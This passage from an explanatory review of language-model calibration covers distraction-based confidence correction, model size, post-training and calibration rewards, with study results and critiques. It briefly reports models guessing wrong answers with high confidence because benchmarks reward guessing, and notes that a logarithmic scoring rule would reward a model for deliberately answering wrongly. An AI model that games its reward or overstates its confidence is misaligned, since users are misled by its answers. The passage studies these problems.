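- A sample corruption puts a misleading cue inside the material the model has to judge. If the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the cue might be "This sentence contradicts the premise."

The method is mainly for questions with a fixed set of answers. With three possible answers, it needs two distracted prompts, one for each answer the model did not choose.

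#### The scaling rule

Let $p$ be the original confidence and $p_j$ the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives to distracted prompt $j$, out of $k$ such prompts. The method computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\ \text{answer changed}} p_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} p_j\Bigr|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ is high when the model often switches answers with confidence, $\delta$ is the shift in average confidence, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. After rescaling $\lambda$ to run from 0 to 10, the method sets

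$$\text{new confidence} = \frac{p}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}.$$

Jawad and Caragea choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each model and task using 200 questions with known answers. The denominator is always above 1, so the correction can never raise confidence.

Suppose a model gives an answer with 90% confidence. With one distractor, it keeps that answer but its confidence falls to 84%. With the other, it switches to a different answer with 80% confidence. Then $\mu$ is 0.40, $\delta$ is 0.08 and $\lambda$ is about 7.5 before rescaling. If the model had kept its answer with 88% confidence both times, $\lambda$ would be about 50, and the correction would lower its confidence less.

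The rule can treat an unstable answer as extremely reliable. If the model switches answers both times but gives exactly 90% confidence each time, $\mu$ is 0.90 and $\delta$ is zero. With the suggested $\epsilon$ of $10^{-10}$, $\lambda$ is then about a billion.

#### Results

The method worked much better with token probabilities than with stated confidence. The ranges cover the three kinds of distractor. For Llama and Qwen, the token-probability column averages seven question sets and the stated-confidence column five. For the other two models, both columns average the same three sets:

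| Model | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.152 → 0.041–0.045 | 0.180 → 0.095–0.100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.263 → 0.038–0.052 | 0.148 → 0.063–0.080 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.206 → 0.028–0.041 | 0.119 → 0.109–0.122 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 → 0.043–0.051 | 0.127 → 0.123–0.130 |

*CaliDist* works equally well on proprietary systems only if they reveal their token probabilities, though Jawad and Caragea make the claim without this condition in their plain-language summary. With stated confidence, the gains for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost vanished. The weakness in the scaling rule may partly explain this, because models often repeat the same round number, which makes $\delta$ exactly zero.

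The large reductions in ECE are also less impressive than they look, because any method that uses the 200 labelled questions can estimate roughly how overconfident the model is on the task and lower its confidence to match. Given the same 200 questions, two standard recalibration methods brought Llama's ECE on sentence pairs from MNLI to about 0.034, compared with 0.028 for CaliDist. On a set of paraphrased tweets, the standard methods reached 0.037 and 0.043. CaliDist's ECE on the tweets is 0.025 in this comparison but 0.070 in the main results for what appears to be the same setup, and the higher figure would make it worse than both standard methods.

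Improved discrimination, measured by AUROC, is better evidence that distraction adds information, because lowering every confidence by the same proportion can't change AUROC. For Qwen3 8B, CaliDist raised AUROC by 4 to 10 points on four question sets, so checking whether an answer stays the same when distracting text is added helps identify errors. CaliDist keeps the original answers, so the improvement comes entirely from the confidence scores.

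### Building a test

A tester can take questions with known answers and prepare several versions of each prompt: one with only the supporting passage, others that add irrelevant text, related text or a contradictory passage of similar length, and one that leaves out the supporting passage. The added text must not change the right answer, and its position should vary because it can affect calibration. For Llama in the study by Liu and colleagues, ECE with contradictory passages was 0.525 when the supporting passage came first and 0.445 when it came last.

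As with any condition, the tester should keep the way of asking the same and report changes in confidence, accuracy and refusals separately. If the change in the gap between confidence and accuracy has a standard deviation of 50 points across questions, measuring the average change to within 5 points takes about 400 questions.

A second run can isolate the effect on confidence. The tester saves the model's answer to the clean prompt, then adds the distracting text and asks the model how likely the saved answer is to be right. If irrelevant text raises the model's confidence in that answer, the text is inflating confidence, whether or not it also makes questions harder.

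Testers need to choose the share of prompts with contradictory passages carefully, because it affects how overconfident a model appears. Suppose a model always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time with consistent passages but 50% of the time with contradictory ones. If every test prompt contains a contradiction, the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 points. If a product's search system returns contradictory passages for one question in five, the gap for its users is 8 points.

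## Model size

A larger model usually gets more questions right, which shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same, as it mostly did when Chhikara added answer options. A tester therefore has to check whether confidence changed too before concluding that larger models are less overconfident.

Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network that training sets. An 8B model has 8 billion of them.

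### Same confidence, more right answers

Chhikara tested LLaMA-3 in two sizes, 8B and 70B. This is a fairer comparison than most, because both models come from the same developer and the same generation:

| Questions | Accuracy, 8B → 70B | ECE, 8B → 70B | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, free answer | 4.8% → 12.7% | 0.810 → 0.760 | 86% → 89% |
| SimpleQA, with options | 44.0% → 55.8% | 0.361 → 0.239 | 80% → 80% |
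| TriviaQA, free answer | 67.4% → 82.9% | 0.221 → 0.070 | 90% → 90% |

The right-hand column is again a rough estimate of mean confidence, which hardly changes. Chhikara concludes that scale mainly improves a model's ability to judge its own certainty, rather than its knowledge, but these figures suggest the opposite, because the 70B model was more accurate than the 8B model but about as confident. The estimate in the top row is the least certain because the models left 16–21% of those questions unanswered, compared with less than 1% in the other two rows.

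Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found the same pattern in eleven open-weight models from three families, ranging from 0.5B to 14B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets. These are the TruthfulQA results for the Qwen2.5 family:

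| Size | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 22.4% | 0.631 | 85.5% | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 42.9% | 0.412 | 84.1% | 0.495 |
| 3B | 59.0% | 0.389 | 97.9% | 0.537 |
| 7B | 69.2% | 0.211 | 90.3% | 0.581 |
| 14B | 78.5% | 0.129 | 91.4% | 0.629 |

Accuracy rose by 56 points from the smallest model to the largest, while estimated confidence rose by about 6 points. Shen explains this difference as accuracy climbing towards a fixed level of confidence.

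The AUROC column also tends to improve with model size. The smallest Qwen model's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, while the 14B model's did so weakly. But this improvement is less consistent than the fall in ECE. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, yet its AUROC was 0.509, which is practically chance.

Small models' overconfidence is also harder to correct. When a model's confidence is above 50%, temperature scaling can lower it towards 50% but never below. If a model always gives more than 50% and is right 22.4% of the time, it will therefore remain overconfident by at least 27.6 points. Shen found that eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set reached this limit. Platt scaling, which adds an offset to the adjustment, can lower confidence below 50%, and it corrected most of the error. Like temperature scaling, it doesn't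 change AUROC.

### When confidence rises with size

In some tests, larger models were more confident as well as more accurate. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested three families of models on questions about medical images, such as X-rays and CT scans. They measured confidence mainly by agreement among 20 answers:

| Family | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
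|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B → 32B | 56% → 65% | 86% → 95% | +30 → +30 |
| InternVL3, 2B → 38B | 55% → 55% | 77% → 77% | +22 → +22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B → 34B | 43% → 47% | 64% → 75% | +21 → +28 |

Across 15 comparisons between neighbouring sizes, calibration improved in eight and got worse in seven.

These results may differ from Shen's largely because confidence was measured differently. Stated confidence was already near the top of the scale in Shen's smallest models, so it had little room to rise. Agreement between repeated answers starts lower, and it rises if a larger model gives the same wrong answer more often. Accuracy on the medical questions also improved less with size, which left less room for the gap between confidence and accuracy to shrink.

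### Comparing models from different families

Comparing one developer's small model with another's large one doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data, post-training and age. These differences can matter a lot. LLaMA-3.1-8B is the same size as LLaMA-3-8B, but in Chhikara's TriviaQA test its accuracy was 8 points higher and its ECE was 0.153 instead of 0.221. That is a little under half of the improvement from moving to the 70B model.

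*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) examined how well models check their own answers. A 7B Qwen model did this better than a 1.5B one, but an 8B DeepSeek model was not as reliable as the 7B Qwen model despite its similar size.

Closed models are worse for this purpose because their developers rarely publish a size. Chhikara treats GPT-4o-mini as an 8B model but says this is an assumption, so the figure can't support a conclusion about the effect of training at equal size. Product tiers are a safer guide, since Claude Opus is presumably larger than Claude Haiku, but they only rank models by size, and a developer may train its tiers differently.

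### Predicting success on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared three open-weight models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as repairing software or configuring a server. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion at a time. Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion, as does Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work.

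Before starting a task, each model saw only its description and estimated the chance of completing it. The researchers averaged five such estimates per task and compared them with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Predicted success below is the success rate plus the published gap:

| Model | TBLite: success, predicted, gap | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success, predicted, gap |
|---|---|---|
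| GLM-5.2 | 73%, 86%, +13 | 62%, 77%, +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55%, 77%, +22 | 32%, 56%, +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42%, 80%, +38 | 22%, 63%, +41 |

The largest model was the least overconfident on both benchmarks. It predicted more success than either small model, but the gap between its predicted and actual success was smaller because it succeeded more often. On one task, which involved a login system, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% success rate. GLM-5.2 completed the task in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never completed it.

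Size can't fully explain the gaps. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are the same size, yet their gaps differ by 16 points on TBLite, more than the 9 points between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2. All three models lowered their predictions considerably on the harder benchmark, so their gaps grew by only 2 or 3 points.

The gaps also depend on the software that connects the model to the terminal. Qwen3.5-9B completed 43% of the TBLite tasks with the program used in the main tests but 25% with another. The request for a prediction doesn't mention the program, so using the weaker one would raise the gap to about 55 points. In the same comparison, GLM-5.2 completed 79.7% of the tasks with the main program, against 72.8% with that program in the main results. The higher figure would cut its gap from 13 points to about 6.

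A second experiment gives better evidence that the larger model was better at judging answers. Each model reviewed the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and picked the one most likely to have succeeded. Random picks would have been right 42% of the time, and the best possible picks 85%. The small models picked correctly 54–55% of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time. Because all the models judged the same attempts, GLM-5.2 could not score higher by producing better attempts, although knowing how to complete the tasks probably helped it spot mistakes.

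### Estimating population statistics

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about health, personality, jobs and pay. One question asked what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The models gave an estimate and a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 9–44% of the time.

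Within model families, larger models gave ranges that contained the true value more often. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained it 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 reached 20.0%, compared with 14.8% for a smaller GPT-5 model. Vendors did not disclose the models' sizes, so the researchers inferred them from product tiers.

More accurate estimates can improve coverage even if the ranges are no wider. If the true value is 40%, a model that estimates 38% with a range of 35–41% includes it, but a model that estimates 18% with an equally wide range of 15–21% does not. Opus's median error was about 23% of the true value and Haiku's was about 90%, so Opus's more accurate estimates could explain much of the difference in coverage.

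The models also answered different sets of questions. Haiku gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions, often because it asked for clarification or declined to estimate, while Opus failed to answer only about 2%. Gemini 3 Pro had a better overall score than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but part of its lead came from a setting in which it skipped about a fifth of the questions and the ones it answered were easier. At the highest reasoning setting, the two Gemini models scored about the same.

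### Wrong answers in place of no answer

The best-known case against larger models comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that the model gave no answer, and then calculated how often a model was wrong when it was not right:

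$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{avoidant}} .$$

For example, a small model might get 20% of questions right, avoid 50% and get 30% wrong, for a score of 0.38. A larger model might get 45% right, avoid 10% and get 45% wrong, which makes it more accurate but raises the score to 0.82.

This share rose strongly as developers used more computation to train the models, which usually means a larger model, more training data or both. Among models without post-training, wrong answers became considerably more common, as did right answers. Post-training reduced avoidance further. Avoidance did not reliably increase with difficulty, so the models kept giving wrong answers even to the hardest questions.

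The "avoidant" category also includes text that doesn't answer the question, which was common in early models without post-training. Responding to a sum with unrelated text isn't a sign of caution about being wrong. Some of the change therefore reflects larger models' greater ability to produce an answer, rather than a loss of caution.

Zhou and colleagues didn't measure confidence either. Their method counts a wrong answer the same whether the model gave it with 30% or 99% confidence, so their results don't conflict with a shrinking gap between confidence and accuracy. The results still matter for users who aren't shown a confidence score. In a separate experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

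One reaction gathered by Science Media Centre Spain was that a study like this has to fix its list of models. This study's list ended with GPT-4 and left out models with more advanced reasoning. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the failures still occurred, but not how often.

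Results from 2026 are more informative and show that the most accurate model can be far from the best at withholding wrong answers. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and lets models decline to answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on it for accuracy but 15th for how often a model declines or admits ignorance instead of answering wrongly, which is essentially the reverse of Zhou's measure.

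The next version didn't clearly improve on this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 0.57, slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 must therefore have added about as many wrong answers as right ones, which makes it worse for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

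### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

On ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. It tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had by far the worst score, 0.367, which was worse even than those of the older Gemini 2.5 models. A model that guessed at random and always gave 25% confidence would have scored about 0.19.

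The larger model in each generation had the better Brier score, but higher accuracy could explain that.

The same model's calibration can also vary widely between tests. Claude Fable 5 was heavily underconfident on Lee's matching task but slightly overconfident on Sánchez's financial questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap between confidence and accuracy on the first and a large one on the second. A tester can't assume that a recent flagship model is well calibrated or badly overconfident without testing it on the intended task.

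### Isolating the effect of size

A clean test needs one family of models, trained in the same way at every size. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) comes close, with three sizes of Qwen3 tested on mathematics before and after the same further training:

| Accuracy / ECE | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 26.8% / 0.531 | 42.5% / 0.468 | 44.0% / 0.474 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 46.0% / 0.391 | 66.0% / 0.221 | 71.7% / 0.174 |
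| Rewards for right answers and calibration | 49.4% / 0.145 | 66.3% / 0.186 | 68.2% / 0.167 |

When training rewarded only correct answers, the largest model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 22 points lower than the smallest model's, and its accuracy was 26 points higher. When training also rewarded calibration, the larger models had no advantage in ECE but were still much more accurate. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

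Comparing the 4B and 8B models before training helps separate the effect of size from that of accuracy, because their accuracy was almost the same. Their calibration was also almost the same, with AUROCs of 0.641 and 0.640, so doubling the size made no visible difference to it.

Testers could extend this to larger differences in size by deliberately matching accuracy. They could use some runs to find questions that both models get right about half the time, and separate runs to measure confidence and confirm that accuracy still matches. Any remaining difference in the gap between confidence and accuracy would then come from confidence, and AUROC would show whether the larger model was also better at recognising its errors.

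Questions that a 70B model and an 8B model get right equally often may be unusual, perhaps because they invite a common misconception. The tester should repeat the comparison with a separate set for each model, chosen so that each model gets about half of its own set right. Unlike a shared set, these sets will differ in subject and wording. If the larger model is less confident in both comparisons, size probably reduces overconfidence beyond its effect on accuracy. If the two models are equally confident in both, the larger model's smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary benchmarks comes from getting more questions right.

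## Post-training and the chat format

Developers of open-weight models often release both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so a tester can vary the training while keeping model size fixed. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate, but it also tends to make its token probabilities too extreme.

### Why a base model can be calibrated

In pretraining, a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the text that came next. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its preferred answer on many two-option questions but is right on only 70% of them. Its average loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or about 0.76. If it assigned 70% instead, the loss would be about 0.61, so training pushes its confidence down towards its accuracy.

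Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general version of this argument. Multiply every probability above some threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale so that they all sum to one. The miscalibration at that threshold, $\delta$, equals the steepness of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at the point where nothing has changed:

$$\delta = \left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1}.$$

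If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so an easy improvement is still available in training. The condition $\delta = 0$ covers only one threshold, so it is weaker than an ECE of zero.

A calibrated base model still makes mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The argument also does not apply to the numbers a model writes when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models on MMLU and found an average ECE of 0.06 for the token probabilities of the option letters. When the same models judged each option separately, ECE was 0.10 with P(True) and 0.39 with stated percentages.

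### How post-training can undo it

#### Imitating confident answers

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model becomes calibrated to the examples. If their writers looked up each fact and stated it without hedging, the model learns to write without hedging even about facts it doesn't know.

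This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is hard to judge from later summaries. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues as finding that instruction tuning is a main cause of miscalibration, while Chhikara cites it as showing that instruction tuning and RLHF can preserve or improve calibration.

#### Reward models that prefer high numbers

In RLHF, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the assistant's answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to existing answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy of an answer above the low-confidence copy, even when the answer was bad.

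Ordinary RLHF lowered Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) in 9 of 12 comparisons by Leng and colleagues, although they report that it made calibration worse. On GSM8K with written reasoning, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%.

Ordinary RLHF is a weak test of the mechanism, though, because the training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model could act on its preference. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives a rough estimate of mean confidence:

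| Llama3-8B, direct answers | Before RLHF | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Professional knowledge | 91% | 91% | 100% |

A preference for high numbers should produce this result, which is much better evidence than the comparison Leng and colleagues emphasise. AUROC on CommonsenseQA also fell from 0.58 with ordinary RLHF to 0.51, so confidence became almost useless for finding errors.

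Retraining the reward model to prefer low confidence scores on bad answers cut ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.173 with ordinary RLHF to 0.121, and adjusting the reward according to the stated confidence cut it to 0.046. AUROC stayed at 0.56 and 0.58, respectively, so both remedies lowered stated confidence without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

#### Paying for guesses

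Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 25% chance on each of the others:

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score with a 3-point penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

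The guesser gets the higher score under ordinary grading, despite its 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and they argue that optimising for such tests produces models that guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, though the paper prints 2. A guess with a 25% chance of being right would then lose 2 points on average. Announcing a penalty may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, since Kim and Jung varied the penalty stated in their prompts with almost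 no effect.

The scoring argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model that guesses a date and says it's 25% sure gets the same mark as one that makes the same guess and says it's 99% sure, so something else must push stated confidence up. Kalai and colleagues also didn't train models under the two scoring rules, so how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks is still unknown.

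#### Losing the alternatives

Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right, B 30% and C 10%. A calibrated model that samples its answers in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, while a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

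*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calls overconfidence a structural consequence of this kind of reward. Developers can limit how overconfident the model becomes by stopping training early or penalising large departures from the starting model.

Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which a model excessively favours certain responses. They found that this extends to multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning aimed at calibration cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%, but too much fine-tuning for performance can make a model's calibration unrecoverable.

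### Base and post-trained models compared

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the fixed format that marks which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. They ran each model in three ways on MMLU and measured the ECE of its token probabilities:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
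|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training added 13 points of ECE and the template added about 3 more. Accuracy rose by 4 points with post-training, far too little to explain the change, so the probabilities must have become more extreme. The increase ranged from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B, and in each family it was larger for the smaller model.

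The effect of the template is less certain. ECE rose with the template for all six models, but by less than 5 points each. Fifteen of the 18 published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions. With P(True), the template lowered ECE for three of the six models.

Chhikara concludes, more favourably, that RLHF can substantially improve calibration. The comparison can't support this because it includes no base models and no model tested both before and after RLHF. It sets GPT-4o-mini, whose size is a guess, against 8-billion-parameter LLaMA models and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Chhikara describes as having had no RLHF. The Qwen model had a lower ECE than the LLaMA models when given answer options, but it is also four times their size.

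### Training on examples against training on rewards

The comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues treats post-training as a single step. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tried to separate its parts. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven benchmarks. One copy learned to reproduce good answers, and another learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for being right. The third used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Confidence came from token probabilities, either for the options or for "Yes" when the model judged its own answer:

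| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Trained on example answers | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which fits the reinforcement learning result, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8.

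Qwen3-4B had also been through reinforcement learning before the experiment began. The results therefore show that training on examples can improve calibration, but they don't show that reinforcement learning had damaged it. The improvement might not carry over to other tasks, since all seven test sets came from the benchmarks used in training. DPO was also at a disadvantage on mathematics and trivia, where the "worse" answer in each pair was an empty reply.

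The published results imply that, on trivia without supporting text, the model's average confidence fell from 72% to 50% after reinforcement learning, while accuracy stayed at 54%. On average, the model went from 18 points overconfident to about 5 points underconfident. ECE was still 0.19 because nearly all the confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. In one tenth of the answers, average confidence was about 1%, but 44% of them were right.

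*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found something similar. Reinforcement learning gave about 3% better accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, but confidence stayed clustered near 100%, much as in the starting model. Confidence was more reliable after supervised fine-tuning. So training on examples can help or harm calibration, depending on whether the examples teach the model how often it is right or only to sound confident.

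### Ownership bias

The chat format has a larger effect when a model rates an answer than when it picks one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use "ownership bias" for the extra confidence an answer gets when it appears as the model's own instead of the user's. It appeared on every test, and these are the averages in percentage points:

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Words, from "very low" to "very high" |
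|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open-weight models | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| GSM8K, same models | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA, same models | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 8 | 11 | 22 |

Models vary widely. With stated percentages on MMLU, the difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

On MMLU, the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn as the model's "own" answer, so three-quarters of these answers were wrong, and they weren't necessarily ones the model would have given. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and still between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

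Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it seems to have generated. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. But the user version presents the answer as part of a question "with answer", not as something the user believes. The requests for percentages and words also ask about "the answer" instead of "your answer". That wording could explain some of the difference, and the model might rate an answer differently if the user argued for it.

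#### Does the remedy improve discrimination?

The proposed remedy, presenting the model's answer as the user's, cut ECE on MMLU by an average of 10 points when confidence was measured with P(True), 18 with percentages and 26 with words. It is easy to try, but a tester could also cut ECE by subtracting a constant from every score.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would distinguish these possibilities. Their Brier scores allow a rough check. If every confidence falls by the same amount $d$, from an initial gap $g$, then

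$$\text{fall in Brier score} = 2dg - d^2.$$

The remedy lowered Qwen3 30B's stated percentages by 35.4 points on average. They had exceeded its accuracy by about 68 points, assuming that all its calibration error was overconfidence. Lowering every percentage by the same 35.4 points would have reduced its Brier score by 0.353, and the actual reduction was 0.354. Across the six models, equal lowering would have reduced the Brier score by 0.191 on average, and the remedy reduced it by 0.195. For stated percentages, the remedy therefore improved the Brier score about as much as subtracting a constant would have.

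The results for words are more promising. The Brier score fell by 0.252, compared with a predicted 0.189, though spreading the scores out without changing their order could also explain the difference. The published plots show a group of wrong answers that received almost no confidence when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own, which suggests that the reframing sometimes lowers scores that should be lower. With P(True), by contrast, Qwen3 4B's confidence fell by 16 points while its ECE barely changed.

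To settle this, a tester should take answers the model actually gave, ask for confidence in both formats and compare the AUROCs. The tester should also subtract a constant, estimated on separate questions, from the original scores. Comparing the result with the reframed scores would show whether reframing works better than this simpler correction.

### Rewarding calibration

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to ignore confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and used the reward

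$$R = z - (q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the answer's Brier score.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, it earns 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, the average is +0.09. In general, the model does best by stating the true chance $p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

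Not every scoring rule encourages both correct answers and calibrated confidence. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, a model that honestly reported 30% confidence in its answer would earn about −0.31 on average. It would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the base model, on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets:

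| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, accuracy plus ECE is about 100% on HotpotQA and the other sets, up from about 93% for the base model. So the model seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer, although its training never rewarded a confidence number. ECE on HotpotQA fell only because accuracy rose.

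The calibration reward lowered the confidence scores and also made them better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Damani and colleagues also had the model analyse its uncertainty in writing before giving a number, so they tested the two changes separately. The written analysis reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 with the ordinary reward and from 0.09 to 0.03 with the calibration reward, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

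A developer who doesn't want to change the training could use a second model to predict when the first is right. On HotpotQA, such a classifier did nearly as well as the model trained with the calibration reward, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On the other datasets, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for that model.

Training for calibration may still reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that accuracy and calibration can pull the network's parameters in conflicting directions during training. This can happen even if the best answer and the best confidence together receive the highest reward, because training may not reach that optimum. Accuracy was about 1 point lower here, but 3.5 points lower for the 8B Qwen3 model trained on mathematics in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*.

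Wang and colleagues showed that calibration rewards also do little to correct confidence values that the model rarely writes. A tester should include question types that were absent from training, where an ECE of 0.21 is still large.

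## Longer reasoning

Many reasoning models let users set a reasoning budget, which limits how much text the model can write before it answers. A larger budget often makes the answer more likely to be right, but its effect on the model's confidence is harder to predict.

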